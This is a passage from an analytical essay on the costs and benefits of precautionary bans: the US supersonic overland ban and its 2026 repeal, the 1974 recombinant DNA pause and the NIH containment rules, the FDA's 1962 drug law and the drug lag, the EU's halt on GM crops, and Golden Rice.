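The ban probably made little difference to large airliners before the 1990s. It is more likely to have held back small business jets in the last twenty years or so. Their boom is weaker, their owners will pay a great deal to save time, and the 2003 flights had shown that shaping an aircraft could reduce its boom. Nobody has measured how much research the ban prevented. When the FAA estimated the savings from repealing it, the only figure it could give was $2.4 million in paperwork over five years.

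### Flying without a boom

Engineers now have two ways to reduce the noise, and they differ in how fast the aircraft can go.

Boom Supersonic, an American company developing an airliner called Overture, relies on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. As a shock wave descends from the cold air at cruising height into warmer air, its lower part speeds up and the wave bends away from the ground. If the aircraft is flying only a little faster than sound, the wave turns back upwards before it reaches the ground, so no one there hears a boom.

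In still air, Mach cutoff works as long as the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. On a standard day sound travels at about 760 mph near the ground and 660 mph at cruising height, so the highest boomless speed is 760 / 660, or about Mach 1.15. According to the FAA's *Supersonic Flight*, ordinary airliners fly at 550 to 600 mph. Mach cutoff would therefore save about an hour between New York and Los Angeles, much less than Concorde would have saved. The highest boomless speed also varies with wind and temperature, so the crew needs good weather data for the whole route. NASA measured the effect in test flights before Boom Supersonic demonstrated it with the XB-1 on 10 February 2025.

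NASA's experimental X-59 can go faster because its shape keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump instead of a crack. It first flew in October 2025 and passed Mach 1 on 5 June 2026 (Hatfield, 2026, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53 (Ryan, 2026, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*). NASA accepted the aircraft from its builder, Lockheed Martin, on 18 November. The agency will next measure the sound over California, and later fly the X-59 over several American communities and ask residents what they think of the sound.

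### The repeal so far

The June 2025 order gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban and set an interim noise standard. The FAA missed that December 2025 deadline and did not release a proposal until 30 June 2026. Under the proposal, an operator could fly faster than sound over land without a special authorisation for each set of flights. It would first have to show the FAA that it could keep overpressure at the ground to 0.11 psf or less, and then follow any conditions the FAA attached.

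The limit is about an eighteenth of Concorde's boom. The FAA based the limit on NASA's Mach cutoff flights and a 1980 government study of Concorde's booms in New England. At that level, the boom is either a low rumble about as loud as background street noise or a pressure change that people don't hear. The FAA chose a limit this strict because it still lacks the data to say how much boom people will tolerate, which is the same reason it gave for the ban in 1973.

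Some acoustics experts say overpressure is a bad measure of annoyance. De Vries (2026) explains in *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* that overpressure leaves out how quickly the pressure rises, how long the boom lasts and which frequencies it contains. International noise experts considered about 70 measures in 2014 and dropped overpressure early. Many prefer perceived level, which weights a sound roughly as the human ear does.

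So the FAA would be replacing one proxy with another. Overpressure tracks the harm much more closely than speed does, and at 0.11 psf its faults may not matter much, because little of the boom is left to annoy anyone. They matter more for low-boom aircraft like the X-59, which would remain barred under the interim rule if they exceeded 0.11 psf, even if the people below hardly noticed them.

| Rule | What it limits | What a quieter boom gains the designer |
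| --- | --- | --- |
| 1973 ban | Speed over the United States | Nothing |
| 1978 addition | Booms reaching the country from flights offshore | Supersonic flight closer to the coast |
| 2026 proposal | Overpressure at the ground | Supersonic flight over land, but only at 0.11 psf or less |
| Planned second rule | Noise at take-off, at landing and in supersonic cruise | Depends on the limits the FAA chooses |

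The environmental groups Earthjustice and the Sierra Club want to keep the ban, partly because supersonic jets burn far more fuel per passenger than subsonic jets. The FAA never meant the ban as a climate rule, but it has worked as one to the extent that it kept supersonic jets from flying. Replacing it with a noise standard would end that effect. However, a limit on emissions would address fuel use directly and would also cover flights over the ocean.

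The 1973 ban remains in force until the FAA finalizes the proposed rule, which it aims to do by mid-2027. Public comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026. De Vries reported ten days later that the FAA had not issued a final rule, and the agency's list of final rules in mid-September did not include one. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that Congress has also been considering a bill, the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act.

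Even then, airlines could not start selling tickets at once, because the FAA must set limits for take-off and landing noise before it can certify a supersonic airliner. The FAA does not expect anyone to apply for certification on the basis of the first rule alone. The president's order requires it to propose a second rule, which covers those limits, by 6 December 2026 and finish it by June 2027. The order also directs the FAA to consider what noise communities will accept. The X-59 surveys are meant to supply that evidence, but in late November NASA had not yet begun the community flights.

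## What did the pause and containment rules for recombinant DNA achieve?

In July 1974, eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off some recombinant DNA experiments. The technique was about two years old. No government had told the biologists to make the request, and nobody had been hurt.

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. Talbot was an official at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research. His paper *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, apart from their main chromosome. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme, cuts up DNA from another organism in the same way, and mixes the two. Some of the loops close again with a piece of foreign DNA inside. The researcher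 puts these loops back into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene every time they divide.

A bacterium with an added frog gene is still a bacterium, since the gene makes up less than a thousandth of its DNA. A flask of such bacteria gives a researcher plenty of copies of the gene to study. If bacteria can also read an added gene, they make the protein it codes for, so bacteria with the human insulin gene can make human insulin.

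### Why biologists became worried

Yi (2025) traces the alarm to the work of two graduate students in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University. One of them, Janet Mertz, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971, Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher teaching there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant but dropped the experiment. In Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an anniversary article in a history of science magazine, Mertz recalls not wanting to create "a monster that killed a million people".

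In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made gene splicing much easier. Scientists began calling Berg for materials. When he asked them about the dangers of what they planned, he found that they had not considered them at all.

Many of these scientists were biochemists with little training in handling germs. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH during most of the controversy, describes laboratories where people handled viruses on open tables and sucked bacterial cultures into cotton-plugged pipettes by mouth (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). In March 1973, smallpox escaped from a London laboratory when a visiting technician caught it and passed it on, and two people died (Peterson, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, 2010).

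### The 1974 letter

In their 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only for careful thought before anyone put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because they disagreed about how dangerous that was.

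The scientists who called for the pause admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or end some worthwhile research. They wanted it to last until researchers had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so the pause had both a condition for ending and an approximate review date.

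Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the moratorium. Britain's Medical Research Council, a government research funder, in effect banned the experiments described in the letter. One company that sold the DNA-cutting enzymes told customers in an enclosed notice not to use them for such work. Compliance was probably easier because the field was small, a few public agencies paid for most of it, and scientists expected the pause to last only months.

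### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Peterson counts 133 molecular biologists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers at the meeting. Three working groups had prepared proposals, and the one on plasmids wanted to sort experiments into six classes by danger.

This drew objections. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of intestinal disease, asked which members of the plasmid group had ever handled germs that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the letter, now called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

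The question was fair, since researchers still had very little direct evidence about the risk. But Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Two ideas broke the meeting's deadlock. One was to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, so that nobody had to vote for or against the whole technique. The other, which the British biologist Sydney Brenner championed, was to breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last evening a law professor also explained how a court might hold scientists liable for an accident. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and the next day only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording.

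In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead under containment. They recommended that precautions be stricter at the beginning and change as scientists learned more about the risks. They also said that a few experiments should still wait, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

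### How the guidelines worked

The day after the conference, a new NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. The NIH took another sixteen months to issue its own guidelines. In the summer of 1975 the committee produced a draft that many scientists thought weaker than the Asilomar statement, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The NIH's director announced the final guidelines on 23 June 1976 (Singer). They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

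The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, which kept bacteria inside the laboratory, and three of biological containment, which made them less likely to survive if they got out.

| Level | What it required |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | The practices of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | A laboratory in which air always flows inwards |
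| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through built-in gloves, with further barriers around them |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA |
| EK2 and EK3 | K-12 that breeders had weakened further, with test results that the NIH committee had approved |

Researchers could weaken the bacteria by making them depend on nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory, or by making them sensitive to sunlight and to the bile acids in the gut. For EK2, no more than one cell in a hundred million was supposed to be able to preserve the foreign DNA outside laboratory conditions, so if a researcher spilled a billion cells, up to ten might preserve it.

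The guidelines followed the reasoning at Asilomar and gave each kind of experiment its own combination of containment levels. The DNA of mammals, especially monkeys and apes, might contain hidden viruses that infect people, so scientists who worked with it needed better laboratories and weaker bacteria than those who worked with frog DNA. The guidelines also banned a few kinds of experiments, including work with the most dangerous germs and toxins and, according to NIH, any deliberate release of the new organisms into the environment.

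Unlike the supersonic ban, the containment rules rewarded safer designs. A biologist who used a weaker strain of bacteria could do experiments that would otherwise have required a more expensive laboratory or been prohibited.

It also meant that some scientists had to wait for the strains. Many people at Asilomar had expected to have weakened bacteria soon, but at a workshop that December, specialists still thought the first would be ready only "in the near future". The pause therefore lasted much longer than seven months for experiments that required such bacteria.

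### Cambridge holds its own review

On the day the NIH announced its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had warned in the press of incurable diseases and even a monster. Two weeks later the council called for a moratorium on P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and set up a board of residents to study the question.

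According to Talbot, the board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of its members knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They visited laboratories, staged a debate between scientists and heard more than 75 hours of testimony (more than 100, according to Distillations). Sources also disagree on whether the council first asked for a pause of three months or six, but it did not adopt the board's recommendations until February 1977.

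The board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra restrictions, such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers. The seven lay people on the board reached nearly the same answer as the experts. The process delayed Harvard and MIT's riskiest work by about seven months and gave the city rules that its residents had helped to write. Several other towns and two states also made the guidelines legally binding.

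### How could a committee do this without a law?

The NIH had no legal power to regulate laboratories, but it could attach conditions to its grants, and the other federal agencies that paid for this research adopted the same conditions. Every university with NIH money needed a local biosafety committee to oversee the work. The NIH relied heavily on these committees because it had too few staff to check compliance itself.

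The NIH guidelines did not cover private companies. In 1977 members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA, many of them meant to close this gap. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium. None of the bills reached the floor of either house, partly because members disagreed and partly because scientists lobbied to leave the matter to the NIH.

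Most companies complied anyway. They had a practical reason to, because the government told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the guidelines. By 1983, 51 companies had voluntarily registered biosafety committees with the NIH.

Because the rules were conditions on grants, the NIH could relax them itself, whereas British ministers in the 1890s needed an Act of Parliament to raise the speed limit above 14 mph. The 1976 guidelines had no procedure for this until the NIH added one in December 1978. Anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal at least thirty days before a committee meeting, the committee debated and voted on it in public, and an official made the final decision. The NIH revised the guidelines this way about every three months.

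The NIH had also enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, ethics, public health or the environment. These are the main steps by which it relaxed the rules:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; no NIH restrictions on those that seemed least dangerous |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, and many researchers had to notify only their local committee |
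| November 1980 | Lower containment for further experiments and less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

In April 1981, two scientists, including David Baltimore, a signer of the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines non-mandatory. But Johnson reports that in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory. This contradicts Distillations, which says the guidelines became non-mandatory in 1981.

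The evidence behind the first relaxation came mainly from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA would not make it cause disease. Later workshops considered animal viruses and plant diseases. The NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks, but it did not propose a formal risk-assessment programme until April 1979, after the first major relaxation.

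Even this flexible system was slow, taking eighteen months after the Falmouth workshop to produce new rules. In that time the NIH published two drafts, held two public meetings, mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people and answered the comments. The consultation probably helped keep Congress from passing a law, but meanwhile researchers had to follow precautions that most specialists no longer thought necessary.

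### Was the danger ever real?

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had performed millions of experiments in twenty years without a documented hazard to public health. This record alone does not show whether the containment worked or the danger was never large.

The period after the rules were relaxed is more informative. About 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, and from July 1981 the NIH exempted research with it. If containment had been preventing serious harm, accidents should have appeared once most researchers no longer had to use it. None did, although the number of experiments grew enormously. So for ordinary experiments the danger was probably always small, and the P3 and P4 laboratories prevented little or no harm to the public.

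That argument does not cover the experiments that remained subject to controls, such as those with toxin genes or dangerous germs. The NIH never ran the comparison for them, and the 1974 letter rightly put such work in a separate class.

MIRI's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's study for an AI safety institute on the conference's lessons. Grace concluded that the dangers were "effectively nonexistent", but found that experts disagree about whether scientists could have seen this from the information they had at the time.

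Some of the reassuring evidence was available at Asilomar. Fredrickson notes that the plasmid group's report there discussed how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for people to absorb it. Two years later, similar reasoning persuaded the experts at Falmouth. Having a few more infectious disease specialists at the early meetings might have saved a good deal of time.

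Other evidence came only from doing the research. In 1977 scientists using recombinant DNA found that animal genes contain long interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can make the protein. Bacteria lack the machinery for this, so most raw animal genes do little in them. Some people at Asilomar already doubted that bacteria could read animal genes, but they realised that the experiments that could settle the question were among those they were restricting. This is the problem of learning by doing that Koh and Sanguanmoo describe. Containment handled it far better than a long moratorium would have, because scientists could still do most of the experiments.

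A short pause was a reasonable precaution given what biologists knew in July 1974. It lasted seven months, and the people who asked for it were halting their own work. Keeping the strict containment rules after the summer of 1977 is harder to defend, because by then the best-qualified experts had agreed that the most common experiments were safe.

MIRI credits the conference with improving laboratory safety in general, a benefit that did not depend on recombinant DNA being dangerous. The lowest Asilomar standard banned eating and smoking in the laboratory, and the next one up also banned sucking cultures into a pipette by mouth. Those habits could infect people with ordinary germs, though nobody seems to have counted how many infections the bans prevented.

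### What the delay cost

The race to clone the insulin gene is the clearest example of how the rules delayed researchers. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat insulin gene into a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, which delayed them by a few months at most.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human insulin gene, so in September 1978 they flew to England to use one at Porton Down, a government centre for research on biological weapons and defence. They ended up with rat insulin because rat DNA from earlier work had contaminated their samples.

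By then they had already lost the race to Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976. Genentech worked with chemists who built the human insulin gene from scratch, and because they never handled DNA from human cells, they could use much lighter containment. Their bacteria made human insulin in August 1978, and the FDA approved it for sale in October 1982.

The rules may have helped decide who won, but they probably had little effect on when patients got the drug. Most of the four years between the gene and the approval went into raising production and testing the product. The NIH required special permission for batches over ten litres, but granted it for insulin. Berg and Singer say that products in general took longer than scientists predicted because manipulating genes proved difficult. They had an interest in defending the pause, but the insulin dates support their account.

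Even if the moratorium delayed every later step by its full seven months, human insulin would have arrived only that much sooner without it, in about March 1982. Nearly all diabetics could already use insulin from pigs and cattle, so any delay did little harm.

Growth hormone is a more troubling case. Doctors used to extract it from the pituitary glands of dead people, and some of the children they treated later died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The version made in bacteria reached American patients only in 1985, so any delay that the rules caused may have led to more deaths. But researchers had made the hormone in bacteria by 1979, and most of the wait came after the NIH had begun to relax its rules.

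For many scientists the main burden was money and time. Berg had already spent tens of thousands of dollars modifying his laboratory. By 1977 he was travelling around the country to argue against restrictive laws and had hardly any time left for research.

### Regret, pride and the questions left out

Watson soon regretted signing the letter. In 1977 he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". He titled another text on the subject *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly* (Watson, 1978).

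Part of his complaint was about tactics. The public had not worried about recombinant DNA until scientists announced that they were worried, and the hearings in Cambridge and the sixteen bills followed. The scientists' own letter did much to prompt legislation, so it is odd that Berg and Singer credit them with heading it off. MIRI says only that the conference plausibly averted regulation. But if the scientists had kept quiet, a journalist might have reported the tumour virus experiments first, and the public would have had less reason to trust the scientists.

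Berg also had doubts. In 1977 an interviewer asked whether he had any regrets, and he declined to answer. The following February he drafted but never published a new letter, pointing out that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. He defended the original letter as honest, telling Discover that he and his colleagues did not know whether there was any danger, so they wrote to their friends to say that. I find this defence more persuasive than the claim about legislation because it does not depend on how things turned out.

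Other critics thought the scientists had defined the issues too narrowly. The organisers kept genetic engineering of people and biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, asked in an open letter for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The organisers had invited one of its members, Jonathan Beckwith, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested instead. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, told the scientists they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society.

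Berg and Singer reply that they left out the ethical questions deliberately, because they had only a few days and the applications were still speculative. The conference would probably not have agreed on anything if it had also tried to settle whether people should alter human genes. But Capron had a good point about who should decide, since the rules remained workable after the NIH brought in outsiders, and the Cambridge board managed without any experts among its members.

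The narrow agenda also left a technical gap. In February 2025, researchers held a meeting called The Spirit of Asilomar to reconsider the questions of the 1975 conference. According to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, a page by one of the organisers, much of the thinking that came out of the conference equated physical containment with safety. That made sense for bacteria in a flask, but containment doesn't help with organisms that people intend to release, such as genetically modified crops.

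In later life Berg was proud of Asilomar, though he also said, "We bungled things." Baltimore, looking back for the anniversary, thought things would have been much worse if they had not acted. Luis Campos, the historian who organised the 2025 meeting, thinks people should remember how unsettled the science was in 1975, when well-trained scientists disagreed and kept changing their minds.

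## How much has delay itself cost?

The recombinant DNA rules probably kept human insulin from patients for a few months at most. Researchers have estimated much larger losses from some other precautions, running to hundreds of thousands of years of healthy life. The best-known estimates concern American medicines and a genetically modified rice.

### The drug law of 1962

From 1938, an American company with a new drug had to send the FDA evidence that the drug was safe. If the FDA did not object, usually within sixty days, the company could start selling it.

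Congress tightened this law in October 1962 because of thalidomide, a sedative that a German company had put on sale in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with missing limbs or other defects. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety until late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to the birth defects. The company had meanwhile given tablets to more than a thousand doctors to try on patients, and the FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States. West Germany had several thousand, though it had only about a quarter as many births overall. Kelsey's delay therefore probably spared thousands of American children.

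She did this under the old law. The 1962 law also required companies to prove with controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so proof of effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. The law's tighter control of drug trials might have prevented some of the 17 cases. Kelsey protected many more people than that, but this supports safety reviews in general and can't be counted as a benefit of the 1962 changes.

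### Peltzman's estimate

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the 1962 law. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a chapter by critics of the agency, calls it the first serious cost-benefit study of the FDA. When counting new drugs, Peltzman separated "new chemical entities", drugs containing a single compound that nobody had sold before, from others, such as new combinations of old compounds.

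| Years | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

Peltzman used the relationship between the size of the drug market and the number of new drugs before 1962 to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He treated the shortfall as the law's effect. To value the missing drugs, he estimated how much more patients would have been willing to pay for them than they would have cost.

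Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in a libertarian magazine, reports that he put the net loss at $300–400 million a year. It says consumers also paid about $50 million a year more for drugs because fewer drugs were competing. He found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug without reducing the share of new drugs that did not work. In an earlier version of the study, which Reason also summarised, he considered what two more years of compulsory testing would be worth if they prevented a disaster like thalidomide.

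*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) criticized the study in the same journal. One weakness of the study is that it attributes the whole shortfall to the law. The four-year averages hide a peak in 1959 and a steep fall before Congress acted. The number of new drugs also fell in European countries that had no such law, and thalidomide had given companies everywhere a reason to be more careful.

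Peltzman's way of measuring value is also questionable. He judged a drug's worth by what patients would pay for it, which is a good guide only if they and their doctors can tell whether the drug works. Congress had passed the law because it thought they often could not. The FDA later had experts review the drugs it had let onto the market between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Some of those products probably had small sales, but the total is still hard to reconcile with Peltzman's finding that ineffective drugs had not been much of a problem.

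### The drug lag

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the availability of new drugs in the United States and Britain. A British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs from 1964, but for the rest of the decade companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked. Wardell found that between 1962 and 1971, drugs that reached both countries went on sale first in Britain more often than in the United States. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. He called this the "drug lag".

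This comparison deals with one of the objections to Peltzman, that scientists had run out of easy discoveries. If that were the cause, both countries should have suffered equally, since the same international companies supplied them. So the law, or the way the FDA applied it, probably kept some drugs from Americans.

The value of those drugs is much harder to estimate. FDA officials replied that many of them were minor variations on drugs Americans already had. Wardell answered with particular cases, estimating, for example, that practolol, a beta-blocker for heart disease, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

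Practolol is an awkward example of the harm done by delay. British doctors prescribed it widely from 1970, but it damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen in others, and its maker withdrew the tablets in 1975. The FDA's caution protected Americans from these injuries. But the same slow process made them wait years for most of the other beta-blockers that also prevented deaths after heart attacks and didn't do this damage.

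*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* adds a comparison within the United States. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it "off-label" for others, without official proof that it works for them. The critics argue that this lightly regulated market shows the proof requirement has little value. That is some argument against requiring separate proof for every use, but a much weaker one against safety reviews, because every drug prescribed off-label has already passed one.

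### Speeding up in 1992

In 1992 Congress tried to shorten the wait with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, describes how companies paid the FDA a fee with each application and the FDA in return had to review applications within set times. Congress renewed the arrangement in 1997 and 2002.

Some of the same researchers then weighed the benefits of faster approval against its dangers. In a working paper, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. They estimated a loss of at most 56,000 life-years from drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. The final study was published as *Cost-benefit analysis of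 the FDA* (2008).

Philipson and colleagues chose the second figure to be as unfavourable to the law as possible. They blamed the law for every withdrawal, including those of drugs the FDA would have approved anyway, and assumed that no patient had benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

The researchers estimated the economic gain from selling drugs sooner and converted it into an equivalent number of life-years. They did not count patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18–31 billion, which implies a conversion rate of $100,000 per life-year. The gain includes drug companies' gains as well as patients'.

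In the worst case, the margin between the law's benefit and its harm is narrower in dollars than in life-years. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at up to $16.6 billion, which values each of the 56,000 lost years at almost $300,000. That is close to the lowest estimate of the gain, $18 billion. But the law would roughly break even only if it had caused every withdrawal and the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody, so it almost certainly did more good than harm.

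This result does not show that the FDA should have asked for less evidence, because the 1992 law left the required trials in place and mainly shortened the time a finished application spent at the agency. In the general test for delay, L, the value of what people learn while they wait, was close to zero for an application sitting in a queue, but two more years of trials might have revealed something about the drug.

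*The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a summary from the economic research organisation NBER, points out that the evidence on the FDA's own policies is thinner than the evidence required to approve a drug.

### Europe stops approving new crops

The European Union approved no genetically modified crops for about six years from April 1998. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) reports that in June 1999 environment ministers rejected French and Greek calls for a formal moratorium. Approvals stopped anyway because Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block them, and together they had enough votes to do so.

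The five governments wanted rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the supply chain. In their declaration, EU.dk's *Statement by the Danish, Greek, French, Italian and Luxembourg delegations* (1999), they also mentioned a need to restore public confidence.

Governments then added conditions for ending the halt. In 2000, the same five also demanded rules on liability for environmental damage, according to BioWorld. The environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, had indicated that the halt would be over by December, when the EU agreed on a stricter approval law. But she said governments were waiting for further proposals, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*. Just Food reported that when another commissioner tried to restart the approval process, six governments stopped him because the European Parliament had not yet passed the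 labelling rules. By March 2003, 19 applications were waiting (Times Higher Education, 2003). Denmark also wanted rules on compensation for damage from modified crops, according to Times Higher Education's *Statements for the minutes on the proposed regulation on traceability and labelling*.

None of these conditions required a finding about the crops. Labels let shoppers avoid a product, which is reasonable to want, but they provide no evidence on whether it is safe. So a seed company could not have ended the halt with any experiment, however convincing. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 had at least tied the end of the pause to a better understanding of the hazard.

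Scientific advice did not settle the matter. Austria banned two kinds of genetically modified maize that the EU had approved. The EU's top scientific committee found no new evidence to support the ban, but Mann (1999) reported for Reuters that the EU was unlikely to take Austria to court soon.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. In September 2006, a WTO panel ruled that there had been a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, although the EU had "categorically denied" it. According to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a summary by the US Trade Representative (USTR), the panel also found that the EU had unduly delayed 24 of the 27 products in dispute and that the separate national bans did not rest on proper risk assessments.

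The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe. It also avoided ruling on whether the precautionary principle is part of international law, according to ASIL's legal commentary *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The panel's judgment on the general halt had little practical effect because the EU had already resumed approvals in 2004, starting with Bt-11, a sweet maize. IISD treats that approval as the end of the halt.

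The EU is now loosening its rules for some plants made with new methods of altering a plant's own DNA. In 2018 its highest court decided that the law on genetically modified organisms also covered plants made with these methods. Parliament and the member states adopted different rules for many of these plants on 17 June 2026. According to the European Commission, the new regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but the old rules still govern these plants until it applies on 17 July 2028.

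The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes a regulation that divides plants into two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants once officials verify this, unless breeders engineered them to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The regulation does not cover plants with genes from unrelated species, so Golden Rice would remain under the old law.

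### Golden Rice

Golden Rice was meant to save children's lives, whereas the crops waiting for approval in Europe were mostly meant to save farmers work or protect harvests from insects. Scientists gave the rice extra genes so that its grains contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight.

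Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated how much healthy life India lost through a ten-year delay in growing Golden Rice. They assumed that farmers could have started in 2002. They estimated that starting then would have saved 5.57 million years of healthy life over the long run, compared with 4.14 million for a start in 2012, so the delay lost about 1.42 million years. These figures include years spent ill or blind as well as years lost to early death. They discounted later years at 3 percent, so a year of health saved in the future counts for less.

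They also worked out how much harm the Indian government must have feared from the rice if it was waiting for rational reasons. A government that weighs costs and benefits will wait only if the feared cost is greater than

G = N × (μ + (1 − q)h) / (μ + h)

They put N, the value of introducing the rice at once, at $2.76 billion. The discount rate, μ, is about 0.03. They set h, the chance in any year that the government learns whether its fears are justified, at 0.1, so the average wait is ten years. They set q, the chance that the fears prove unfounded, at 0.5. The fraction is then about 0.61, and G is $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year over ten years.

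The $199 million is the smallest feared cost that would explain the delay, and Wesseler and Zilberman use it as a measure of the opponents' influence. Newspaper readers could easily mistake it for the yearly damage done by the delay. The calculation assumes that the government was holding back a finished product. If breeders had nothing suitable to plant, the delay is weak evidence of what the government feared.

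Most of the other assumptions are cautious. Wesseler and Zilberman used a pessimistic forecast in which the rice saves about 204,000, or 9 percent, of the 2.3 million healthy years that India loses to vitamin A deficiency each year. They valued each year at only $500. But the result depends heavily on the starting date. If the rice had been ready in 2007, the same calculation gives a loss of about 660,000 healthy years by 2012. If it was not ready until after 2012, the loss for that decade is zero.

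### Was the rice ready?

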